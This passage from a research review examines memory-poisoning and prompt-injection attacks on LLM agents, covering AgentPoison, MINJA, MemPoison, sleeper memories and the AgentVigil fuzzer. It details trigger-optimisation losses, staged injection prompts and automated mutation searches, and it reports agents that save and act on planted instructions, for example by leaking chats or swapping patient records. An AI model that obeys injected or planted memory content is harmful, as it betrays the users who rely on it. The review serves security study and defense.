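| Method | Retrieval | End-to-end | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 81.1% | 62.6% | 0.7 |
| Corpus poisoning (CPA) | 58.1% | 48.7% | 6.0 |
| AutoDAN | 47.7% | 43.7% | 5.1 |
| BadChain | 27.1% | 41.6% | 3.9 |
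| GCG | 20.0% | 39.2% | 3.3 |

AgentPoison had the highest retrieval rate in all twelve combinations and the highest end-to-end rate in eleven, but its lead was much smaller end to end. Retrievals containing only planted records were a quarter as common with GCG as with AgentPoison, yet GCG's end-to-end success rate was well over half of AgentPoison's. Either one planted record among several genuine ones is often enough to mislead an agent, or the end-to-end measure counts many failures that the planted records did not cause.

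Every method planted the same small number of records. Chen and colleagues chose small numbers because the methods became harder to tell apart as the number grew. Planting so few records puts corpus poisoning at a disadvantage, since it relies on planting many passages.

Corpus poisoning nevertheless had a higher end-to-end success rate than AgentPoison on EHRAgent with Llama 3 and the contrastive embedder, at 72.1% against 65.6%. Neither percentage is possible with exactly 100 test cases, but both are consistent with 61, which would mean 44 successes for corpus poisoning and 40 for AgentPoison. With so few cases, a difference of four successes could easily be chance.

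### Which losses mattered

Chen and colleagues removed the four losses one at a time to see what each contributes, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder. Each cell gives retrieval success followed by end-to-end success, in percent.

| Version | Agent-Driver | StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 80.0 / 56.8 | 65.5 / 58.6 | 98.9 / 58.3 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 / 51.0 | 25.5 / 42.0 | 65.6 / 37.7 |
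| Without compactness | 63.0 / 54.0 | 38.6 / 47.0 | 82.0 / 59.0 |
| Without target generation | 81.3 / 55.1 | 57.1 / 45.9 | 90.2 / 83.6 |
| Without coherence | 83.5 / 57.7 | 67.7 / 52.8 | 95.4 / 70.5 |

Both retrieval losses matter. Removing the uniqueness loss lowered retrieval by 23 to 40 points, and removing the compactness loss lowered it by 17 to 27 points. This supports the idea of moving triggered queries into a remote, tight cluster.

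The case for the target-generation loss is weaker. It improved end-to-end success by 12.7 points on StrategyQA but by only 1.7 on Agent-Driver. On EHRAgent, the attack succeeded far more often without the loss (83.6%) than with it (58.3%). Retrieval and action success both fell slightly there without the loss, so neither explains the improvement. One possible reason is that the loss rewards the stated decision to delete data, while end-to-end success depends on the command itself.

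A simpler explanation may be that the complete method was tested on a different set of EHRAgent cases from the reduced versions, which would make the EHRAgent column an unfair comparison. The four end-to-end figures for the reduced versions all fit 61 test cases (23, 36, 51 and 43 successes), but no whole number out of 61 gives the complete method's 58.3%.

The coherence loss made triggers less conspicuous, as intended, with little harm to retrieval. Removing it raised the perplexity of triggered driving queries, a measure of how poorly GPT-2 predicts them, from 14.8 to 36.6. On EHRAgent, perplexity was 505 even with the complete method and 955 without the coherence loss.

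### Fewer records, shorter triggers and damaged triggers

Chen and colleagues say that AgentPoison works with one planted record and a one-token trigger, but they tested these conditions separately. Average retrieval success was 62.0% with one planted record and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 planted records and a one-token trigger. Neither figure shows how well a single record would work with a one-token trigger. In the one-record test, either the agent must have retrieved one record at a time or the researchers must have used a looser definition of retrieval success, because one planted record cannot fill several places, as the strict definition would require.

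AgentPoison also reports tests that changed the trigger in the query but not in the planted records. On Agent-Driver, inserting three random letters reduced retrieval success from 80.0% to 46.9%, while inserting an extra word reduced it only to 78.4%. Random letters lower retrieval more because they can break up several tokens at once. Replacing the trigger with a paraphrase gave 66.0%, which suggests that much of the trigger's effect on the embedding comes from its meaning.

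On StrategyQA, retrieval success in this experiment was oddly higher with damaged triggers (84.9% to 92.9%) than with the intact one (65.5%). Accuracy on queries without any trigger was also about 50% instead of 65.7%, although damage to the trigger can't affect those queries. Something else about the set-up must have changed, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the trigger survives damage.

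### Transfer to other embedders

An attacker who can't get a copy of the victim's embedder may search for a trigger using a different one and hope it works on the victim's. Chen and colleagues tested this with five open embedders and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which outsiders can use but not inspect. They report that triggers generally transferred well on all three agents, and better between embedders with the same type of training. DPR, ANCE and BGE share one type, and REALM and ORQA share the other.

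AgentPoison attributes the transfer of triggers between embedders to similar training data, which would make the same region of text unusual for many of them. It is therefore unclear how well a trigger would transfer to an embedder that a company trained on its own private records. None of the six embedders is newer than 2023.

### Tests on newer models

No independent rerun of the three original experiments on models from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The closest is a test by Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, who rebuilt AgentPoison and several other attacks for their own question-answering, coding, driving and web agents. They count an attack as successful when the agent shows the behavior the attacker wanted, such as deleting a database or stopping the car. These are some of their success rates for AgentPoison:

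| Model | Questions | Coding | Driving | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48.9% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 57.3% | 78.4% | 95.2% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 28.5% | 86.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 37.9% | 76.5% | 48.8% | 86.7% |

The newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5-mini did worse than its 2024 predecessor on question answering and driving, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the web attacks but carried out most of those on the coding agent. Feng and colleagues do not report how many records they planted or how often those records were retrieved, and their software can insert poisoned text directly into what the memory returns. Their results are therefore better evidence that newer models will act on planted records than that AgentPoison still gets those records retrieved.

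*MemPoison* also tests retrieval, with one planted record among 2,000 and, apparently, GPT-4o-mini as the model. The attacker had to enter the record through conversation instead of writing it into the database. When the memory system stored text unchanged, AgentPoison's end-to-end success rates were 72% on a personal assistant, 51% on a medical agent and 43% on a financial one. Many newer memory systems use a language model to extract and rewrite what they save. On one of these, A-Mem, the rates fell to 31%, 8% and 6%, and on two others, LangMem and Mem0, they never exceeded 2%. The rewriting model sometimes dropped the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or stored it in a separate record from the harmful content. These figures come from the developers of a competing attack, who adapted AgentPoison to a setting it was not designed for, but the same failures would affect any attack that needs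 an exact phrase to survive in memory.

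## Planting records without access to the database

AgentPoison's attacker writes records directly into the agent's memory, which few outsiders can do. Later attacks get the agent to write the records instead. The agent saves new records as it works, so the attacker only needs to influence the text it works from. That text can be a question from another user of the same agent, or a web page or document that the agent reads for a user.

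### How MINJA works

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* presents an attack called MINJA. Zhen Xiang of the University of Georgia worked on both this paper and AgentPoison. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker can send queries and read the answers, but can't edit the memory or change anyone else's queries.

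The attacker wants the agent to mistake one thing for another. In the main example, the goal is for the agent to look up patient B whenever anyone asks about patient A, which may lead A to take B's prescription. This requires a record in memory that pairs a normal question about A with reasoning about B. A normal question would never lead the agent to produce such a record, so the attacker works in stages.

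1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds an "indication prompt", a series of short statements claiming that A's data has moved to B's file and that the agent should look there.
2. The agent accepts the claim. Its reasoning opens with a "bridging step", which notes that A's data is now under B, and continues with a lookup of B. The agent saves the question and the reasoning as a record.
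3. The attacker asks again, leaving out the last of the added statements. The agent retrieves the earlier record as a worked example and reasons in the same way, although the question now gives it less reason to. It saves this exchange too.
4. The attacker keeps removing statements, four or five times in all, until only the ordinary question is left. The final record pairs that question with the bridging step and the lookup of B.
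5. Another user asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the attacker's records because the questions are alike, copies their reasoning and answers from B's file.

The gradual shortening makes the records easier to retrieve, because removing the false statements makes the questions more similar to genuine ones. MINJA also needs no artificial trigger, because anyone who asks about patient A has to supply the patient's number, which serves as the trigger. Some agents save a record only if the user approves of the result, but here the user is the attacker and can approve it.

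The researchers tested nine swaps in each of six settings. For each swap, they mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions containing the victim's name or number. For the question-answering agent, they used 10 attack queries, 30 ordinary ones and 10 new questions. The injection rate is the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the malicious reasoning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of new questions for which it did so.

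| Agent | Swap | Model | Injection | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III data | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU data | One drug for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, a shopping agent | One product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, a shopping agent | One product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | A wrong answer for the right one | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
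| Question answering | A wrong answer for the right one | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rate was 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two points on average for the health-records and shopping agents, and by 10 points for the question-answering agent.

These tests favored the attacker. The health-records agent began with four records and the others with none, and the 50 ordinary queries never mentioned the victim. When a question about patient A arrived, the attacker's records were probably the only ones about that patient. Even unrelated records could weaken the attack. On MIMIC-III, whose questions are short and similar, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the researchers raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100. On eICU and in the shop, it stayed above 80%.

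### A memory that already holds genuine records

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the patient swap with and without genuine records about the victim. The experiment used one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the indication prompt. The agent retrieved up to three records by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

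With an empty memory and two attack queries, the swap worked in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gave the agent six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, the rates dropped to 6.67% and 0%. GPT-4o-mini's injection rate fell from 100% to 26.67%, while Llama still accepted nearly all the false claims but no longer acted on them. Sending four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference. Increasing the number of retrieved records to ten raised the success rates to 38% and 27.27%.

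The experiment is small and its reporting is inconsistent. Rates of 6.67% and 26.67% are impossible with 50 cases, but would fit one successful attack and four successful injections out of 15. The attacker also sent far fewer queries than in the original study. Still, the drop is steep, and it makes sense because genuine questions about a patient resemble each other more than they resemble a question with a false claim attached.

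*MemPoison* tests MINJA in the same 2,000-record memory as AgentPoison. When the system stored text unchanged, MINJA's attack success rate was 45% on a personal assistant, 6% on a medical agent and 29% on a financial one. The attack was easy to notice because the malicious record also came up for ordinary questions, and the personal assistant's accuracy on those fell from 93% to 46%.

### Getting past memory systems that rewrite text

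MINJA depends on the agent storing its reasoning intact. The memory systems that rewrite text, which also weakened AgentPoison, tended to split that reasoning into separate notes or drop some of its steps. MINJA's ASR never exceeded 26% on A-Mem, 3% on LangMem or 14% on Mem0.

MemPoison has three features meant to help it survive the rewriting. First, GPT-4 writes a statement in which the trigger and the harmful content depend on each other, so that the memory system is more likely to store them as one fact. Second, the trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organization, because language models usually leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. Third, as in AgentPoison, the trigger moves any text containing it into a tight cluster away from ordinary records.

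Let T(x, s) be a statement that joins the trigger x to a text s. The search uses a batch of B such texts and three losses:

L_ent(x) = −(1 / (B·|x|)) Σⱼ Σₜ log p(token t is part of a name | T(x, sⱼ))

L_conc(x) = (1 / B) Σⱼ ‖f(T(x, sⱼ)) − m(x)‖²

L_iso(x) = (1 / (B·N)) Σⱼ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖f(T(x, sⱼ)) − cₙ‖)

The first loss, L_ent, is low when a separate model trained to find names in text classifies the trigger as a name. The second is AgentPoison's compactness loss with the distances squared. The third replaces the uniqueness loss, and it stops falling once a text is more than δ from a cluster center. For each position in the trigger, the program uses the gradient of L_ent to shortlist name-like tokens, then chooses the one that gives the lowest weighted sum of the other two losses.

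In the same test, MemPoison's own attack had these success rates on triggered queries:

| Memory system | Personal | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| LangMem | 83% | 77% | 79% |
| Mem0 | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The joining statement matters most. Without it, the same trigger scored 0% on all three agents with Mem0. Without the name-like wording, the rates were 68%, 36% and 62%. Three-token triggers worked best because single tokens were not distinctive enough and the memory system paraphrased longer triggers more often.

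The researchers also tried the attack on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent with a long-term memory. In the chat, they presented harmful medical advice as the user's own preference, then asked medical questions containing the trigger in a new session. The attack success rate was 96% with GPT-4o, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But it was 88% with Claude in an earlier test, where a separate memory system stored and retrieved the memories and Claude only used them to answer. Claude seems to have resisted mainly by declining to store the advice.

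Talking to Hermes directly also assumes that the attacker can use the victim's agent. This assumption is realistic for a team assistant with shared memory. *MemPoison* gives the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, which serves everyone in a channel and builds up context there. To reach a private assistant, the attacker has to put the text in something the assistant will read.

### Four ways into an agent's memory

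*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who have no account with the agent and can only supply material such as web pages, emails and files. The paper identifies four "write channels" through which such material can enter long-term memory.

The simplest way to plant a record is to have the agent read a text with an explicit instruction to remember something, which the agent then saves. In a variant, the instruction takes effect only after the user gives a common reply such as "yes".

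The system prompt can also contain a standing policy, such as to save anything relevant or important, and the model selects what to save. An attacker can then plant a record without giving a command. For example, a network guide can state as fact that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain address, or a file can describe a supposedly successful past task that included a harmful step.

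The third channel is compaction, in which the agent condenses the history and saves the result when a conversation gets too long or a session ends. An attacker can repeat a claim in different words so that it looks important, and can make the text long enough to trigger compaction.

Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. If an attacker gets the agent to take a harmful step during the task, that step becomes part of the skill. Each later run that ends without an error can count as evidence that the procedure works.

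Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on the open-source assistant OpenClaw and on Hermes Agent, which they call HERMES. Both agents used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In this benchmark, the ASR is the share of cases in which a language model judges that the agent's memory ends up containing the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, whether or not the agent acts on it. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of these successful writes after which the agent's behavior reflects the instruction in a later session, when the user asks about a related subject.

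The "Both" columns show the product of the two rates, which is the share of all cases in which the attack both wrote to memory and changed later behavior. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | Both | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for a reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
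| Repetition before compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| Invented past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Poisoned skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 42.7 |

The average ASR across the two agents is 50.46% and the average RSR is 41.05%, but attacks changed later behavior about eight times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw. HERMES saves information more freely and puts the saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents become easier to poison as they write to memory and retrieve from it more freely. The results fit that conclusion, although two agents are a small basis for a general rule.

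For emails, Slack messages and web pages, the researchers placed the attacker's text next to the user's request and labeled it as untrusted external data, rather than having the agents fetch it with a tool. Success rates could therefore differ in ordinary use. They could also differ with another model.

### Sleeper memories on models from 2026

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack on six commercial and open-weight models. Their attacker hides text in a document so that the assistant saves a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand or for uploading exported files to a certain server. They call the memory a sleeper because it stays unused until a later conversation makes it relevant.

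The attacker uses one template for many documents and false memories. One language model proposes a wording for the template, and the researchers try it on a batch of examples. A second model reviews the failures and suggests why the assistant ignored or distrusted the text, and the first model revises the wording. This search needs no access to the target's internals. The attacker can also reword the false memory to bring its embedding closer to those of likely future questions, while another model checks that the meaning stays the same.

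The tests used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was about the assistant's conversation, such as the user's tastes or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was about actions, such as how to handle files. Some assistants save memories by calling a tool, while others rely on a separate program that monitors the conversation. The table shows how often the false memory was stored.

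| Model | Conversation, own tool | Conversation, separate program | Actions, own tool | Actions, separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

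These differences come partly from the software around each model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately, giving every model the same number of false memories so that models with few successful injections could still be compared. A retrieval program selected a false memory about actions in 94–98% of cases when the user's new request was related to it, and in only 13–18% when the request was unrelated. Once the memory was in the model's input, the agent acted on it in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

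For the whole chain, from document to related request, success rates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation and from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. The 3.0% is presumably Claude's, since it stored so few of those memories. Claude resisted the attack mostly by not saving the memories, as Opus 4.6 did in the Hermes test.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public web interfaces. The false memory appeared in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that the problem exists in the products but don't measure how often a new attack would work.

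### Cases in deployed products

In an earlier demonstration against a real product, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the app then leaked everything the user typed and every response, including in future chats. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a web link that led to a malicious image, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024). Rehberger's proof of concept sent the text to his own server, and OpenAI released a fix for the app.

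Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory as a form of advertising. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Many were attached to buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, and some were in health or finance. Free software can add such buttons to a website, and its promoters advertise it as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

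The click makes the planted text part of the user's own message, so the assistant has less reason to distrust it than an instruction found in a web page. Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. It notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier.

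## Automatic search for injected instructions with AgentVigil

Injected text that works on one agent may fail on another, and a person writing it by hand can try only a limited number of wordings. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that tries them automatically. It starts from a collection of known injections, has a language model rewrite them, tests each new version on an agent and builds on the versions that succeed. Five of the nine authors, including Zhun Wang, Tianneng Shi and Dawn Song, are at Berkeley, and two are at UC Santa Barbara. The researchers first called the program AgentFuzzer, after fuzzing, a long-established software-testing method.

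### Fuzzing software and fuzzing agents

A fuzzer looks for faults in a program by making many random changes to a valid input, called a seed, and checking whether any version crashes the program. Many fuzzers also record which branches of the code each input reaches. An input that reaches a new branch becomes a seed, even if nothing crashed, because further changes to it may expose a fault deeper in the program. Testers call this grey-box fuzzing because it uses some information from inside the program, while black-box fuzzing uses none. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, credit the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

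A fuzzer gets much less feedback from an agent. An outsider sees only whether the attack succeeded, not how close a failed text came, so the search can turn into random guessing. Changing characters at random mostly produces gibberish, which a language model ignores. Recording which branches run wouldn't help much either, because an agent runs much the same code whether the model reads a file or overwrites it. Each test is also slow and expensive, since the agent has to work through a whole task.

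AgentVigil assumes an attacker who uses only indirect prompt injection and cannot see inside the model or the agent's software. The attacker learns whether an attack worked from its external effects, for example by checking the inbox where the agent was told to send private data. The attacker can also use the agent like any other customer and practice on tasks similar to those of real users. That access is a reasonable assumption for a commercial product, but not for a company's internal assistant.

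### Seeds, mutations and scores

The initial seeds are templates from earlier research, online sources and the researchers' own ideas. They use familiar tricks such as assigning the model a role, imitating the markers that separate parts of its input, or disguising the instruction. Each template has blanks for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so AgentVigil can test one template on many tasks. In a benchmark, AgentVigil can fill in the user's task exactly, but an attacker posting a product review would have to guess the task or use a template without that blank.

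After testing the initial templates, AgentVigil repeats a short cycle.

1. It selects a promising seed.
2. It picks one of five mutations at random, and a helper model carries it out. The helper can shorten the seed, expand it, rephrase it, write a new text in a similar style, or combine the seed with another one.
3. It tests the new version on a sample of tasks and gives it a score.
4. It adds the new version to the collection, with a record of which seed or seeds it came from.

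The score rewards a seed for succeeding often and for succeeding where no other seed has. If AgentVigil tests a seed on n pairs of user task and attacker's goal, and the seed succeeds on k of them, including m that no earlier seed had broken, then

s = k/n + α · m/n

where α sets the weight of the bonus. Without the bonus, the search could fill up with variations on a single trick that all succeed on the same easy tasks. The bonus depends on the order of testing, however, since the first seed that AgentVigil tests earns it for every pair it breaks.

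### Choosing the next seed

Always mutating the seed with the highest score would neglect seeds that have had few chances. AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1 (Upper Confidence Bound 1), which comes from research on a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The rule adds a bonus to the score of any option that the gambler has rarely tried:

U = s + c · √( ln(V + 1) / (v + ε) )

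Here v is the number of visits to the seed, V is the total across all seeds, c sets the weight of the bonus, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each new version adds one visit to its parent and every earlier ancestor, so the bonus shrinks for a seed with many descendants.

In this invented example, α and c are both 0.5, AgentVigil has tested seeds A and B on 20 pairs each, and all the seeds together have 19 visits.

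| Seed | Pairs broken | Newly broken | Score | Visits | Bonus | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.06 |

AgentVigil mutates B, even though A succeeds more often, because it has hardly explored what B might lead to. After three more visits to B, the values would be 0.86 for A and 0.85 for B, and AgentVigil would choose A next. With c = 0.1, it would have chosen A from the start, because the values would have been 0.65 for A and 0.57 for B.

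Wang and colleagues don't give the values of α, c or ε, and their algorithm doesn't specify how many visits a new seed starts with. If a new seed starts with zero and ε is tiny, its bonus outweighs any difference in score, so AgentVigil would nearly always take the best seed that it had not yet mutated.

The researchers describe the selection as based on Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from game-playing programs that explore a tree of possible moves. AgentVigil keeps a tree of seeds and their descendants, but it compares all the seeds at once, whereas a game program usually works down the tree from the top. AgentVigil's method is therefore closer to the gambler's problem than to a full tree search.

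### Results on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a set of attacks on web agents that use both text and images. The attacker in VWA-adv tries either to mislead the agent about what it sees, such as an object's color, or to make it do something else, such as add an item to the shopping cart. The researchers used only the attacks delivered as text.

Wang and colleagues divided each benchmark into a search set, on which AgentVigil developed its prompts, and a test set. The AgentDojo sets contain 142 and 173 pairs, and the VWA-adv sets contain 99 and 100 tasks. The AgentDojo sizes exactly match those produced by splitting each suite's user tasks and injection tasks as evenly as possible and pairing tasks only within each half. If they split the tasks this way, the test set contains no user task or injection task from the search set, which makes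 it a demanding test.

AgentVigil ran for ten rounds on each benchmark, producing three new prompts per round on AgentDojo and ten on VWA-adv. GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting. The success rates on the search sets were:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Benchmark's handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's initial templates | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

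On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 percentage points gained came from the initial templates, which were mostly things people had already written. The search added the other eight points, or about 11 pairs. On VWA-adv, the search contributed nearly half of the gain.

The final AgentDojo figure of 71% combines the results of five prompts. Wang and colleagues selected the five with the highest scores and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. Five prompts that each succeeded independently on 22% of the pairs would together reach 71%. Real prompts tend to succeed on the same easy pairs, so the individual rates were probably higher than 22%, but the researchers don't report them. They also don't say how many handwritten prompts the 38% covers. If there were fewer than five, the comparison favors AgentVigil.

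For VWA-adv, the 70% appears in the description of the search, while the results table for the five selected prompts lists 60% on the same tasks and model. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 70% probably includes every task on which any prompt succeeded during the search, and the 60% only those on which the five best succeeded. The 60% is the better figure to compare with the other results.

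### Transfer to other tasks and models

An attacker may have to develop a prompt on one agent and use it on another. The researchers tested the five best prompts from each search on unseen tasks and on models not used in the search. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Search set, handwritten | Search set, AgentVigil | Test set, handwritten | Test set, AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
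| AgentDojo | o3-mini (searched) | 38 | 71 | 34 | 65 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 49 | 28 | 43 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 22 | 22 | 25 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (searched) | 36 | 60 | 44 | 59 |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 47 | 29 | 54 |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 | 31 | 51 | 42 |

The prompts transferred well to new tasks. On the model used in the search, the attack success rate fell by six points on AgentDojo and one on VWA-adv. Transfer between models was uneven. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were more vulnerable to AgentVigil's prompts than to the handwritten ones, but GPT-4o was no more vulnerable to them on AgentDojo, and on the test set it resisted them slightly better than the handwritten ones. The 59% that Wang and colleagues cite in their introduction for GPT-4o on unseen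 tasks comes from VWA-adv, where they had run the search on GPT-4o itself.

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the handwritten attacks did better than AgentVigil's in all four comparisons. After reading the outputs, the researchers suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simple prompts than to elaborate ones. The prompts AgentVigil developed on OpenAI's models worked poorly on Claude, but the researchers don't report running the search on Claude itself, which might find better ones.

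The researchers also tested a later version of o3-mini and the open-weight model QwQ-32B on AgentDojo. On the test set, AgentVigil reached 76% and 74%, compared with 49% and 47% for AgentDojo's own attack. Two other handwritten attacks, from the benchmarks OpenPromptInjection and InjecAgent, did worse. For o3-mini, the paper's text gives 74% and 53% instead of the table's 76% and 49%, but the lead is large either way.

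The handwritten attacks were much weaker on some types of task than on others. In AgentDojo's Workspace suite, with o3-mini, they succeeded on 20% of the search set, compared with 63% for AgentVigil. When the goal on VWA-adv was to make the agent do something else, they never succeeded on the search set, while AgentVigil succeeded in 58% of cases. But these breakdowns don't match the published totals. Weighted by the number of pairs in each suite, AgentVigil's AgentDojo results for o3-mini average 64%, not the published 71%.

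### Simple defenses

Wang and colleagues also tried the selected prompts on agents with simple defenses. On AgentDojo, one defense was a classifier trained to spot injections, another repeated the user's request after every tool call, and a third put special markers around tool results and told the model to give priority to the user. On VWA-adv, the defenses were markers with a similar instruction, paraphrasing untrusted text, and the two combined.

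| Benchmark | Defense | Handwritten | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 38% | 71% |
| AgentDojo | Classifier | 13% | 25% |
| AgentDojo | Repeated request | 21% | 12% |
| AgentDojo | Markers | 36% | 49% |
| VWA-adv | None | 36% | 60% |
| VWA-adv | Markers | 34% | 29% |
| VWA-adv | Paraphrasing | 27% | 33% |
| VWA-adv | Markers and paraphrasing | 30% | 27% |

The researchers claim that AgentVigil consistently beat the handwritten attacks on the defended AgentDojo agents, but it did worse than those attacks when the agent repeated the user's request. It also did worse in two of the three defended settings on VWA-adv, where it lost its advantage on average. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the prompts.

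AgentVigil had developed all these prompts on undefended agents. When Wang and colleagues reran the search on an agent that repeated the user's request, the new prompts succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 12% for the old prompts and 21% for the handwritten ones. Repeating the request had therefore blocked particular prompts without making the agent much harder to attack. The 74% is slightly above the rate with no defense, but only by about four pairs. The researchers report no such rerun for the other defenses, so the low success rates against those defenses may be equally misleading.

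### What the search contributed, and a test on a shopping site

To see which parts of AgentVigil mattered, the researchers replaced its initial templates with AgentDojo's handwritten prompts, and progress stopped after about four rounds. In another run, they chose seeds at random instead of using the scores and UCB1, and the search improved much more slowly. Because that run removed both scoring and UCB1, it can't show whether UCB1 is better than taking the seed with the highest score.

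Wang and colleagues report attacking agents in "real-world environments", by which they mean a local copy of a shopping site from the benchmark WebArena. The site runs on Magento, which many real shops use, and the researchers avoided live shops for ethical reasons. The user asked the agent to find a phone screen protector and list the reviewers who praised its resistance to fingerprints. The attacker, with an ordinary customer account, had posted a review containing one of the prompts developed on VWA-adv. When the agent read the reviews, it followed the instruction and opened a web address the attacker had chosen. Other versions led it to download a malicious file or put private information into a web request. The researchers report no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work over a task of more than ten steps.

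AgentVigil's developers describe it as the first automatic attack of this kind that is both effective and scalable. A close competitor, *AdvAgent*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections for web agents.

### Fuzzing inside the browser

It is particularly easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded against an AI assistant built into a web browser. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer that opens a generated page in a real browser and asks the assistant to process it. The page contains a hidden link that nobody would click without following the injected instruction, so a click means the attack succeeded. If the assistant doesn't click, a language model uses the result to write a new page.

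According to the abstract, the best AI browsers and extensions failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round. But in the body of the paper, Cohen calls these figures illustrative and projected, and the agent he tested was a simulation built for the purpose. The percentages therefore don't measure how real products perform, though the fuzzer may well be useful.

### VeriGrey and feedback from tool calls

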